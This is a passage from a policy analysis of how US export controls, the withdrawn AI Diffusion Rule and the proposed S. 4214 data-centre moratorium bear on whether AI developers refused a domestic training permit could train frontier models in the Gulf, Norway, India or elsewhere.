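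The UAE is the only Middle Eastern country with this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Saudi Arabia's Humain still depends on licences. Washington has allowed Humain to buy 35,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. In a single cluster, these could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. The Californian start-up Luma AI moved some of its computing to Saudi Arabia after the approval, mainly for inference. Its chief executive said the approval had removed the biggest uncertainty. Luma AI had also just raised $900 million in a round led by Humain, so cheap computing was not the only attraction.

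### Could a refused developer train there?

Suppose Congress passed a pure place rule, a permit law that applied only to data centres in the United States, and the government then refused OpenAI a permit. OpenAI could move the run to Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, where it is the main tenant, once the first phase opens. It would need no export licence or new landlord, and its engineers could work from San Francisco. The moving cost M would be low compared with the earlier examples, although the run would displace whatever OpenAI had planned to do with those chips.

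But the US government could block this route fairly easily. OpenAI and Oracle are American companies, so Congress could make the permit a developer rule that also covers their work abroad. BIS could also remove OpenAI from the list of approved buyers, which it created by regulation and can amend the same way. The threat of removal might be enough to deter OpenAI, because removal would affect everything it hoped to build in the UAE, not just one run. This adds to the expected penalties F in the break-even condition.

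Removal from the list would not by itself stop a run on chips already in Abu Dhabi. According to Epoch AI, G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI would only be using them. BIS would also have to require G42 to turn away developers without a permit. G42 would have strong reasons to comply, because the first phase is only a fifth of Stargate UAE and the remaining 800 megawatts need new chips every few months until 2028.

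Switching chip suppliers would not free the Gulf states from American control. Humain uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American companies. Chinese chips might be available in small numbers, but the UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China, and buying them would risk its access to better American chips.

Moving its headquarters to Abu Dhabi would leave OpenAI worse off. The list covers AI companies with headquarters in the United States, so OpenAI would probably lose its place and have to apply as an Emirati company. BIS would then examine its record, including the refused permit. G42 is preparing to become an American company because American status makes chips easier to get. If it does, a developer rule would cover its own training runs as well.

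The US government would find it harder to stop a foreign newcomer from training in the Gulf. UAE government agencies can import chips without a licence, and one of them could train a large model for its own use. Humain has an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI on national AI capabilities for Saudi Arabia and the wider region. A US permit law would not normally apply to either project. The US government could attach conditions to Humain's licences, but to do the same for the UAE agencies it would first have to withdraw the exemption it has just granted.

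The Trump administration might not want to use the chips to enforce a permit, because doing so would put its relationship with the UAE at risk. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department justified the exemption partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investment in the United States. A dispute over one American developer would be easier to contain, because BIS could act against the developer without restricting the UAE's own purchases.

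Congress could also change the policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its security risks. Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, before MGX used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Democrats will control both chambers from January and can hold hearings on the matter, so a developer that signs a five-year lease in Abu Dhabi cannot assume that the current terms will last.

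### War, security and electricity

The war with Iran helped the UAE get its chips, but it also made the country's data centres a target. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

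Construction continued. Jasmin told Khaleej Times that Khazna had bought equipment early and stored it on site, and that all its existing data centres kept running. But six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the rest of the campus. Four of them said that it will probably spread the data centres across the country instead of building them on one site. Officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. G42 says that work is going ahead as planned.

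Spreading out the campus would make it less useful for the largest runs because, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out, distance between the chips slows training. This matters less for runs near the threshold. Khazna designs most of its future data halls for up to 50 megawatts, about what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs, and its individual AI clusters could reach 250 megawatts. A dispersed campus could still host many threshold-scale runs, but a developer that wanted a full gigawatt for one model would be better off in Texas.

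An attack during a run need not destroy the model if the developer keeps copies elsewhere, but the developer would lose chips and time, and perhaps its only permitted place to train. Training in Saudi Arabia carries a similar risk. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people, and days later the country postponed its main investment conference, where Humain's chief executive was to speak.

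Those copies would need protection, as would the model on the chips. A developer that trains in Abu Dhabi puts its most valuable asset in a building owned by a foreign company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. Earlier US administrations feared that American technology could leak from the UAE to China. OpenAI evidently accepts some of this risk already, because the local chips must hold a model's weights to answer requests. It could limit the damage by serving only older models there, but a training run would expose its newest one.

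Electricity is a smaller obstacle in the Gulf than in many countries. Aigazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity* cites SemiAnalysis as reporting that Stargate UAE will have four 340-megawatt gas turbines on site. The desert heat reduces their usable output to around one gigawatt. That is only just enough for the chips, and cooling and other equipment will also need power. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has borrowed up to 1.4 billion riyals (about $370 million) for substations and grid connections.

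Developers care more about how quickly a data centre can be built than about the price of electricity, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026). The paper ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive countries for data centres, largely because big projects move fastest there. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a three-month wait for a training permit would cost about $125 million if the chips stood idle, and much less if they did other work. The delay cost D could still be far larger for a developer that feared losing its lead to a competitor.

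### Norway, the United Kingdom and India

Norway, the United Kingdom and India are further from the war than the Gulf is, and US law gives Washington less control over chips there. According to Mondaq, the general licence requirement for advanced chips applies to countries in certain export-control groups. It does not cover these three, so an American laboratory can usually send chips to any of them without a licence and without being on a list of approved buyers.

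Not all the sites outside the Gulf are ready for a large training run. OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025, with 230 megawatts planned near Narvik. It would be slightly larger than the first phase of Stargate UAE and would run on hydropower instead of gas. Stargate UK is on hold because of energy problems, according to Clubic. In India, the conglomerate Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar for 2027. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it would hold 450,000 Nvidia chips, but lists the type of chip as uncertain.

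A developer that wanted to escape a US permit would have to choose between a site that could be ready sooner and one that the US controls less. Abu Dhabi is the most likely to have a large cluster in the coming months, but BIS decides who may import chips there without a licence. In Norway or India, BIS would first have to write a new rule, and the developer might finish its run before the rule took effect.

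## The AI Diffusion Rule: using chip exports to decide where models are trained

BIS has already written one rule that covered Norway and India as well as the Gulf, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted close allies and limited exports to most others. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. It is probably still the most detailed plan any government has published for using chip exports to influence where developers train the largest models.

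### How US law follows a chip abroad

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology leaving the United States and still apply to American items once they are abroad. Sending such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers may each need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction and can carry conditions.

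Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, destination, recipient and end use. BIS measures performance as "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, sets the threshold for the strictest category at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack their performance into a small area.

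Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American design software or equipment.

Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with American software, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a customer in India orders it. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* defines a "direct product" of software as the immediate result of using that software. The chip is a direct product of the American software, and it scores above 4,800. Under the 2024 rules, these two facts did not make a licence necessary, because the foreign direct product rule for AI chips applied only to certain destinations, and India was not one of them. The Diffusion Rule replaced the list of destinations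 with the word "worldwide", so the shipment to India would have needed a licence or an exception.

BIS cannot inspect a factory in Taiwan as freely as one in Texas. But TSMC uses American software and equipment to make all its advanced chips, so defying BIS over one order could put its whole business at risk. An input rule is therefore easier to enforce against the few companies that make chips than against the many that use them.

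### The three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule exempted 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the EU. A company in one of these countries could generally receive chips without a licence if it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in any of the 18 or in the United States. The strict controls on China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo did not change. The countries in between, about 120 of them, faced limits on their chip imports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE were in this middle group.

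To use the exemption, a chip owner in an allied country had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent any company from outside the allied group enough computing to train a closed model above the rule's threshold. This would have kept an Indian developer from escaping its own country's limits by renting a large cluster in Norway. The United States counted as part of the group, so an American laboratory could have rented the same cluster freely. The rule as written therefore did nothing to stop an American developer from going to Norway to avoid a permit at home.

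### How many chips the middle group could import

The rule allowed four ways to send chips to a middle-group country. It set its limits in total processing performance, which the table converts into H100s.

| Route | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | about 1,700 a year for each recipient | Certificate from the recipient |
| Ordinary licence | about 50,000 for the whole country in 2025–2027 | BIS expected to approve up to the limit |
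| National validated end user | about 320,000 for each company in a country by the end of 2027 | Security measures and BIS approval |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing in any one country | Security measures, BIS approval and limits on the company's worldwide distribution |

Universal status was open to companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing in those countries, and an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A country could double its allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with the US government on security and export controls.

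Even under the low-volume exception, a supplier had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million units or more, about 200 H100s, according to a summary of the rule on the legal site JD Supra.

BIS intended the country allocation to let companies develop "any AI models short of the frontier". On the earlier assumptions, however, a single cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about eight weeks. The allocation was therefore too large to prevent threshold-scale runs, unless a country's buyers divided the chips between them. BIS was thinking of much bigger runs, and expected developers to build, by the end of the decade, clusters many times larger than any that existed at the time.

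### Example: 100,000 chips in India

Suppose the rule had stayed in force and an American company wanted to put 100,000 H100s in India. The cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

The low-volume exception would cover less than 2 per cent of the order. An ordinary licence would not work either, because the cluster is twice India's three-year allocation. If India had signed an agreement to double its allocation, this company would have used the entire doubled amount.

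Universal status would let only a very large company put 100,000 chips in India. Those chips could make up no more than 7 per cent of the company's computing, so it would need at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide, about twice the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. A company with 500,000 H100s could put 35,000 in India. That cluster would be much smaller than the company wanted, but could still finish a threshold-scale run within 90 days.

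National status would be the best route for most companies. The American company's Indian subsidiary could apply, and 100,000 chips would fit within the limit of 320,000. The subsidiary would have to convince BIS that it could protect the site against theft and diversion, but it would not have to explain what it planned to train or how it would test the model.

So the rule required the company to apply to BIS before building a cluster of this size, but did not forbid it. A permit law would need the same requirement to cover American developers abroad.

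### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). They covered unpublished, or closed, weights from models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Published weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best published ones. BIS worried that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere immediately.

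A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that developers produced abroad with US-controlled chips. If an Indian company had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, the weights could have fallen under US law even though Indian engineers had done all the work in India. The company would then have needed a licence to send the weights to Brazil. It could still have used the model at home or sold access to it over the internet, since BIS placed no new restrictions on selling access.

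The rule's control on model weights would have done little to help enforce a US permit, because it applied to weights going to foreign countries. A laboratory that trained a model in Britain without a permit would want to bring the weights to the United States, and the control would not have covered that transfer because it is not a re-export. Stopping the laboratory would take a rule governing the US market, such as a ban on selling or using models from unapproved training runs.

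The threshold also allowed a developer to begin a run at home, stop just short of 10^26 operations and send the unfinished weights abroad without a licence. A permit law could close this gap by counting all the operations used to train a model, wherever they take place.

### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day the government announced it, Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. The company argued that bureaucracy and weaker competition would waste America's technological advantage without improving its security. Nvidia had a lot of sales to lose, but its argument is relevant to permits. Controlling training through chip exports works only while developers need American chips. If the limits persuade foreign buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers, a later US permit law will have less influence over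 them.

Governments in the middle group disliked being treated as less trustworthy than their neighbours. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in it, so a data centre in Poland faced limits that did not apply across the border in Germany. The European Commission objected publicly in January 2025, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The Trump administration took up both complaints. It announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. BIS also cited the diplomatic damage of giving partners "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. The agreement with the UAE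 that month set a yearly limit that, if the chips were H100s, was ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the country for three years.

BIS stopped enforcing the rule at once but did not repeal it until 19 November 2026. In the meantime, suppliers were unsure which controls still applied. NTD reports that the decision not to enforce the rule made it possible to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China, and that nobody knows how many were shipped. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, report that guidance that such shipments needed a licence was issued on 31 May 2026, more than a year after enforcement stopped.

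### What applies in December 2026

No worldwide licence requirement for chips has replaced the Diffusion Rule. Before November, American rules required licences to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with Chinese or certain other parents, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added five countries and the controls on remote access. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the separate arrangements described in the previous section.

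The table compares how an American company could build the 100,000-chip cluster for its own use in five countries.

| Place | Under the Diffusion Rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | No licence, with a certificate | No licence |
| India | Validated status, or a licence within the country's limit | No licence |
| Malaysia | Validated status, or a licence within the country's limit | No licence for a US-headquartered recipient, with monthly reports |
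| UAE | Validated status, or a licence within the country's limit | No licence for companies on the approved list |
| Saudi Arabia | Validated status, or a licence within the country's limit | Licence |

An American developer that wanted to avoid a permit could build abroad more easily now than under the Diffusion Rule. That rule limited how many chips went to most countries, regardless of who used them. The current rules depend mostly on whether a Chinese company will own or use the chips.

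The November rule also removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. It is stricter than its predecessor in one respect, because a chip factory now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the company that designed them. Designers with headquarters outside a group of mostly allied countries cannot get authorised status, so even Israeli companies will face disruption unless BIS has already approved them. This makes it harder for a newcomer in a third country to design its own chips and have them made in Taiwan.

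BIS decides case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, BIS, 2026). BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

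### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence act by 4 December, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which relies partly on unnamed sources. Both chambers still had to pass the act, which they have done every year for half a century.

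The AI OVERWATCH Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. At that stage, it would have given Congress 30 days to block individual chip exports (MS NOW, *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*). The bill has since changed. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or better, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in the version circulating in November. Both say it would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

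The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This could help a permit office, which would otherwise struggle to find out that someone was assembling 30,000 chips in a foreign data centre. But a chip's location does not show who is using it or whether it is training a model. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that objection is weaker now that Nvidia has announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its own tracking software.

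The third bill, the MATCH Act, would further limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Under the current text, the government would negotiate with allies first and then extend the controls to foreign suppliers.

The package omits the GAIN AI Act. The Senate included it in its version of the defence act in October 2025, but a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got it removed. It would have required chipmakers seeking certain export licences to offer the chips to American customers first. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* adds that chipmakers would have had to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. That could have kept chips from a foreign newcomer hoping to replace an American developer after the government refused it a permit. Senator Jim Banks, who championed GAIN AI, now backs AI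 OVERWATCH.

None of these bills would require an American company to hold a training permit before it used chips abroad.

### What Americans may support abroad

Some export rules apply to people as well as goods. They define a US person as an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is usually not a US person, but its American employees are.

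In October 2022 BIS restricted what US persons could do to support advanced chipmaking in China. The limits applied anywhere in the world, even to work that involved no controlled goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). An American engineer could therefore need a licence to help a Chinese factory with equipment that contained nothing American. A year later BIS adjusted the limits so they would not unduly prevent Americans from working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

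BIS extended this approach to AI training in one narrow case. On the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Under the statement, a US person who knows that a model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence may need a licence to support its training for a Chinese company.

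These limits would not stop an American researcher from going to Abu Dhabi to train an ordinary commercial model, and BIS probably could not extend them to cover this by regulation. The Export Control Reform Act lets it restrict US persons' activities only in connection with listed subjects, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress would have to add training without a permit to the list or put a developer rule in the permit law itself. The chipmaking controls are still a useful precedent, because through them the United States already regulates Americans' technical work abroad when it cannot control the equipment.

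### Could the rule have supported a permit?

BIS could have extended the Diffusion Rule to block most attempts to move an American training run abroad on American chips. It could have made every licence and exemption conditional on a promise not to host a threshold-scale run for an American developer without a permit. Chip owners in allied countries already had to make a similar promise about developers from outside the group. With the new condition, almost every suitable new cluster would have been closed to a developer refused a permit, so its moving cost M in the break-even condition would have become very high, and the other costs of moving would have mattered much less.

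The rule's purpose differed from that of a training permit. BIS based it on a statute that treats American technological leadership as part of national security, and concluded that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. An official following that policy might approve a foreign cluster because it helped an American laboratory train faster, even if a permit office might want to stop a run on that cluster until the laboratory had improved its safeguards.

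BIS expected controlled diffusion to have some safety benefit, because it would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world. But the security conditions were meant to prevent theft and diversion. They did not require a developer to show that a model was safe to train, so an American laboratory with good security could have met them even if it was reckless about safety. They also did not restrict training inside the United States.

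The rule also did little about chips that were already abroad. It applied when someone exported, re-exported or transferred a chip, so a company could keep using a cluster it had built before the rule. A permit law that relied on the same approach would be weaker the longer it was delayed, as more chips reached foreign data centres. BIS now maintains that using installed chips for a prohibited purpose can count as a transfer. If the courts accept that, BIS could try to apply the same reasoning to training without a permit, though it would first need authority to prohibit the use of chips for such training.

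### Chips that the rule could not control

Chips made without American technology are outside US export controls, but very few advanced chips clearly qualify. Even Chinese factories have relied on American equipment and software. In May 2025, alongside its withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US rules, because Huawei had probably violated export controls to get them designed or made (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). A company in Malaysia that also buys from Nvidia has reason to take the warning seriously. But a Chinese developer that can no longer get Nvidia's best chips has much less to lose by ignoring it, so the controls restrict fewer chips in practice than they do in law.

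The size of that gap depends on how many chips China can make, and public estimates differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The first figure came from an official defending export controls and the second is a company's target, so neither is a reliable count of what Huawei produced. Neither figure includes AI chips made by other Chinese firms.

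An Ascend 910C has roughly 80 per cent of an H100's speed in training calculations. Huawei's output would therefore equal about 160,000 H100s a year on Kessler's estimate and 480,000 on the reported plan. The smaller number of chips would be enough for five 90-day threshold-scale runs at once, and the larger number for 15. In practice there would be fewer runs, because many of the chips would serve customers and Chinese developers might not achieve 40 per cent utilisation.

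This is still a small supply by the standards of frontier developers. The higher figure is less than a third of the capacity of the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the unofficial guess for a 2026 frontier model, would need about 416,000 H100s for 90 days, or nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in the year.

Chinese chip supply is therefore a bigger problem for a permit threshold of 10^26 than for a rule aimed only at the largest runs. The supply mainly helps developers in China, whose demand already exceeds it, so few chips are left for an American laboratory that was refused a permit or for a new developer in the Gulf. Both would still depend on chips that the United States can control, at least until Chinese production grows enough to serve customers abroad.

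## A building moratorium tied to an export ban: S. 4214

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would limit new data centres at home and, through American control over chips, abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, six months before his bill on superintelligence. Section 3 would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a set of AI laws. Section 4 would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws.

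### What section 3 would halt

Under the U.S. Senate text, a site of any size counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". A site also counts if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it either uses liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt test by splitting a large site into small buildings.

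The bill does not define "at scale", so its effect on smaller sites is uncertain. Under the earlier assumptions, a site just under 20 megawatts could perform 10^26 operations in about seven months with H100s, or four months with GB300s. A court would probably consider that training at scale.

Companies could not start new projects, finish half-built ones or upgrade existing data centres. The definition includes a site's equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade.

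The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. Under those laws, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI, and the government would need policies to prevent job losses. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject proposed centres. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

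The first condition is approval for release, and none of the conditions requires a training permit. The bill sets no deadline for passing the laws. It also sets no fine or prison term for building during the moratorium, but the Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

### What developers could still train

A developer could keep training models of any size in existing data centres. The largest known data centre could finish more than 180 threshold-scale runs a year.

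The moratorium would limit the largest runs first. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the unofficial guess for a 2026 frontier model, would take about 25 days at that site. If the compute used for frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run would take about four months there in 2027 and 21 months in 2028. Developers could combine several sites or use chips that now run models for customers, but they would eventually have to slow that growth.

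Companies that already have chips would gain an advantage. OpenAI could keep its existing capacity, while a newcomer would have to rent from existing owners, who could charge more as demand grew. The moratorium would therefore restrict entry to frontier AI regardless of developers' safety records, so a careful developer without chips might never start while a careless one with a large data centre could carry on.

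### How section 4 is meant to prevent leakage

Without section 4, a company that could not build in Texas could send its chips to Norway or India, usually without an American licence. Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit such exports if the hardware was for an AI data centre, or for training or running models at scale. The company could build in Norway only after Norway had passed laws comparable to the ones Congress must pass to end the moratorium.

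The Diffusion Rule sorted countries largely by their relations with the United States, whereas section 4 would sort them by their laws. It would require only comparable laws, not a moratorium, so a country that passed them could keep building with American chips while the moratorium halted work at sites in Texas. Some construction would then still move abroad, though to a place with the protections the sponsors want. A small, rich country with spare electricity might pass the laws to attract that construction.

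Probably no country would qualify immediately if the Commerce Department read the conditions strictly. European labour and environmental laws might satisfy some of them, but the EU AI Act does not require government approval for every AI product or make companies share their gains from AI. China already makes companies register many public AI services and assess their security before launch, so it may come closer than Europe to meeting the approval condition, but it would fail others, such as the community veto. In Saudi Arabia, the data centres of state-backed Humain might break the rule against subsidies.

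A lenient Commerce Secretary could decide differently, because the bill does not define "comparable" or set a procedure for judging countries. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, describes the requirement more loosely, as laws that protect humanity from AI risks and protect workers and the environment. The Secretary might accept the EU's laws on that basis.

The export ban would begin on the day of enactment, when the United States would have none of the required laws. If no other country qualified either, chipmakers could not supply new AI data centres in America, or supply US-controlled hardware to new ones anywhere else. Foreign governments could fairly complain that Washington was demanding laws it had not passed. But if the ban started only after Congress passed those laws, companies would have time to ship large numbers of chips abroad.

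The export ban also has no end date. The future laws would lift the moratorium at home, but exports to countries without comparable laws would remain illegal unless Congress changed section 4.

A training permit law could use the same idea with a much shorter list of conditions. If the United States exported chips for large clusters only to countries that also required permits for training runs that reach the threshold, a laboratory refused a permit at home would have to apply for another in Norway. More governments could accept that single condition than the full list in S. 4214. The laboratory might still find a country that granted permits more easily.

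### Chips abroad, remote access and foreign hardware

The table applies the bill to six activities, assuming that none of the foreign countries has comparable laws.

| Activity after enactment | Position under S. 4214 |
|---|---|
| Build an AI data centre in Texas | Prohibited |
| Train in an existing Texan data centre | Allowed |
| Send chips from the United States to a new AI site in Norway | Prohibited |
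| Train on American chips already installed in Abu Dhabi | Allowed, unless a new use counts as a transfer |
| Rent chips in Texas from abroad | Allowed, subject to other US rules |
| Build in Malaysia with chips outside US control | Outside the bill |

Section 4 would prevent owners of chips already abroad from moving them to another country without comparable laws, or handing them to a new user in the same country, for AI work. It would not make anyone return the chips or switch them off. BIS also takes the disputed view that putting installed chips to a prohibited new use counts as a transfer, so it could apply the ban to a data centre that switched from weather forecasting to AI training.

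Foreign clusters would gradually shrink, because the ban also covers replacement parts. It has no minimum performance threshold and applies to any semiconductor or product containing one, including network equipment and data storage. Exporters of ordinary memory chips would therefore have to find out whether a buyer meant to use them for AI. The sponsors' summary describes a narrower ban, on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware".

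The wording may even disrupt supplies to the United States. An American company might send memory chips to Taiwan for assembly into servers that will replace failed ones in an existing data centre in Texas. The bill seems to forbid the shipment because the chips are for an AI data centre and Taiwan lacks comparable laws. The sponsors presumably did not intend that, but the bill contains no waiver.

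Section 4 does not mention remote access. A foreign developer could still rent existing chips in America, and an American laboratory refused a permit under some other law could rent existing chips in Norway, which may already have enough for a threshold-scale run. The export ban would not prevent this, though the laboratory's moving cost M would rise as capacity became scarcer. The ban would hinder a developer planning a gigawatt site abroad much more, because the site would need new hardware. In Abu Dhabi, for example, it could leave Stargate UAE with only the chips that had arrived before enactment.

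For chips made in Taiwan, the ban would also depend on the foreign direct product rule. The bill does not mention that rule, so the Commerce Department might have to extend it worldwide, as the Diffusion Rule did. Even then, the department could do little about Chinese chips sold by companies willing to ignore US law.

### Would construction move abroad or would China gain?

Much of the criticism concerns China. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum likened a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, suggesting the bill be renamed the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". China could gain even if no American company built anything abroad,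 because it could keep building while the United States paused.

How quickly that would happen is uncertain. In an opinion piece, *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, Lacalle (2026) reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. He also cites a Chinese ministry's figure that the country's AI computing capacity grew by 146 per cent in a year. If that rate continued and the American total stayed frozen, China would overtake it in a little over two years.

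China probably could not keep growing so fast because, as Lacalle acknowledges, it lacks access to advanced chips. By the estimates in the previous section, Huawei would need three to nine years to make enough AI chips to match the largest American data centre alone. Huawei could expand, and other Chinese chipmakers would add to the supply, so the American lead would shrink, but probably not in two years.

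The sponsors respond to fears of a race with section 4, the export ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) claims that the ban will "stop a global race" to build dangerous AI. It also notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did.

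Section 4 reasonably answers the concern that companies would build in Norway or the Gulf, because those sites would need American chips. It is a weak answer on China. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report on Sanders's website, notes that the export ban would cover China, but existing US controls already deny the country Nvidia's best chips. The ban would therefore add little pressure on Beijing, which matters because Hassabis and Amodei had made their support depend on other countries slowing down.

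The bill has gained support since the spring. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) listed nine cosponsors in June, and *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, counted 20 in November. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and co-author of the evaluation bill S. 2938, has also called for a moratorium on data centres (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, Newsweek, 2026). But S. 4214 faces the same January deadline and risk of a veto as Sanders's later bill.

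### State restrictions in New York and Texas

New York and Texas restricted data centres in 2026. Neither can stop companies from moving their hardware to another state, so their restrictions apply only within their borders and have no equivalent to the export ban in section 4.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order on 14 July that paused state environmental permits for large data centres for up to a year. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education facilities. The order applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more, so a developer could still build a 49-megawatt site, which would have roughly enough power for a threshold-scale run in 90 days.

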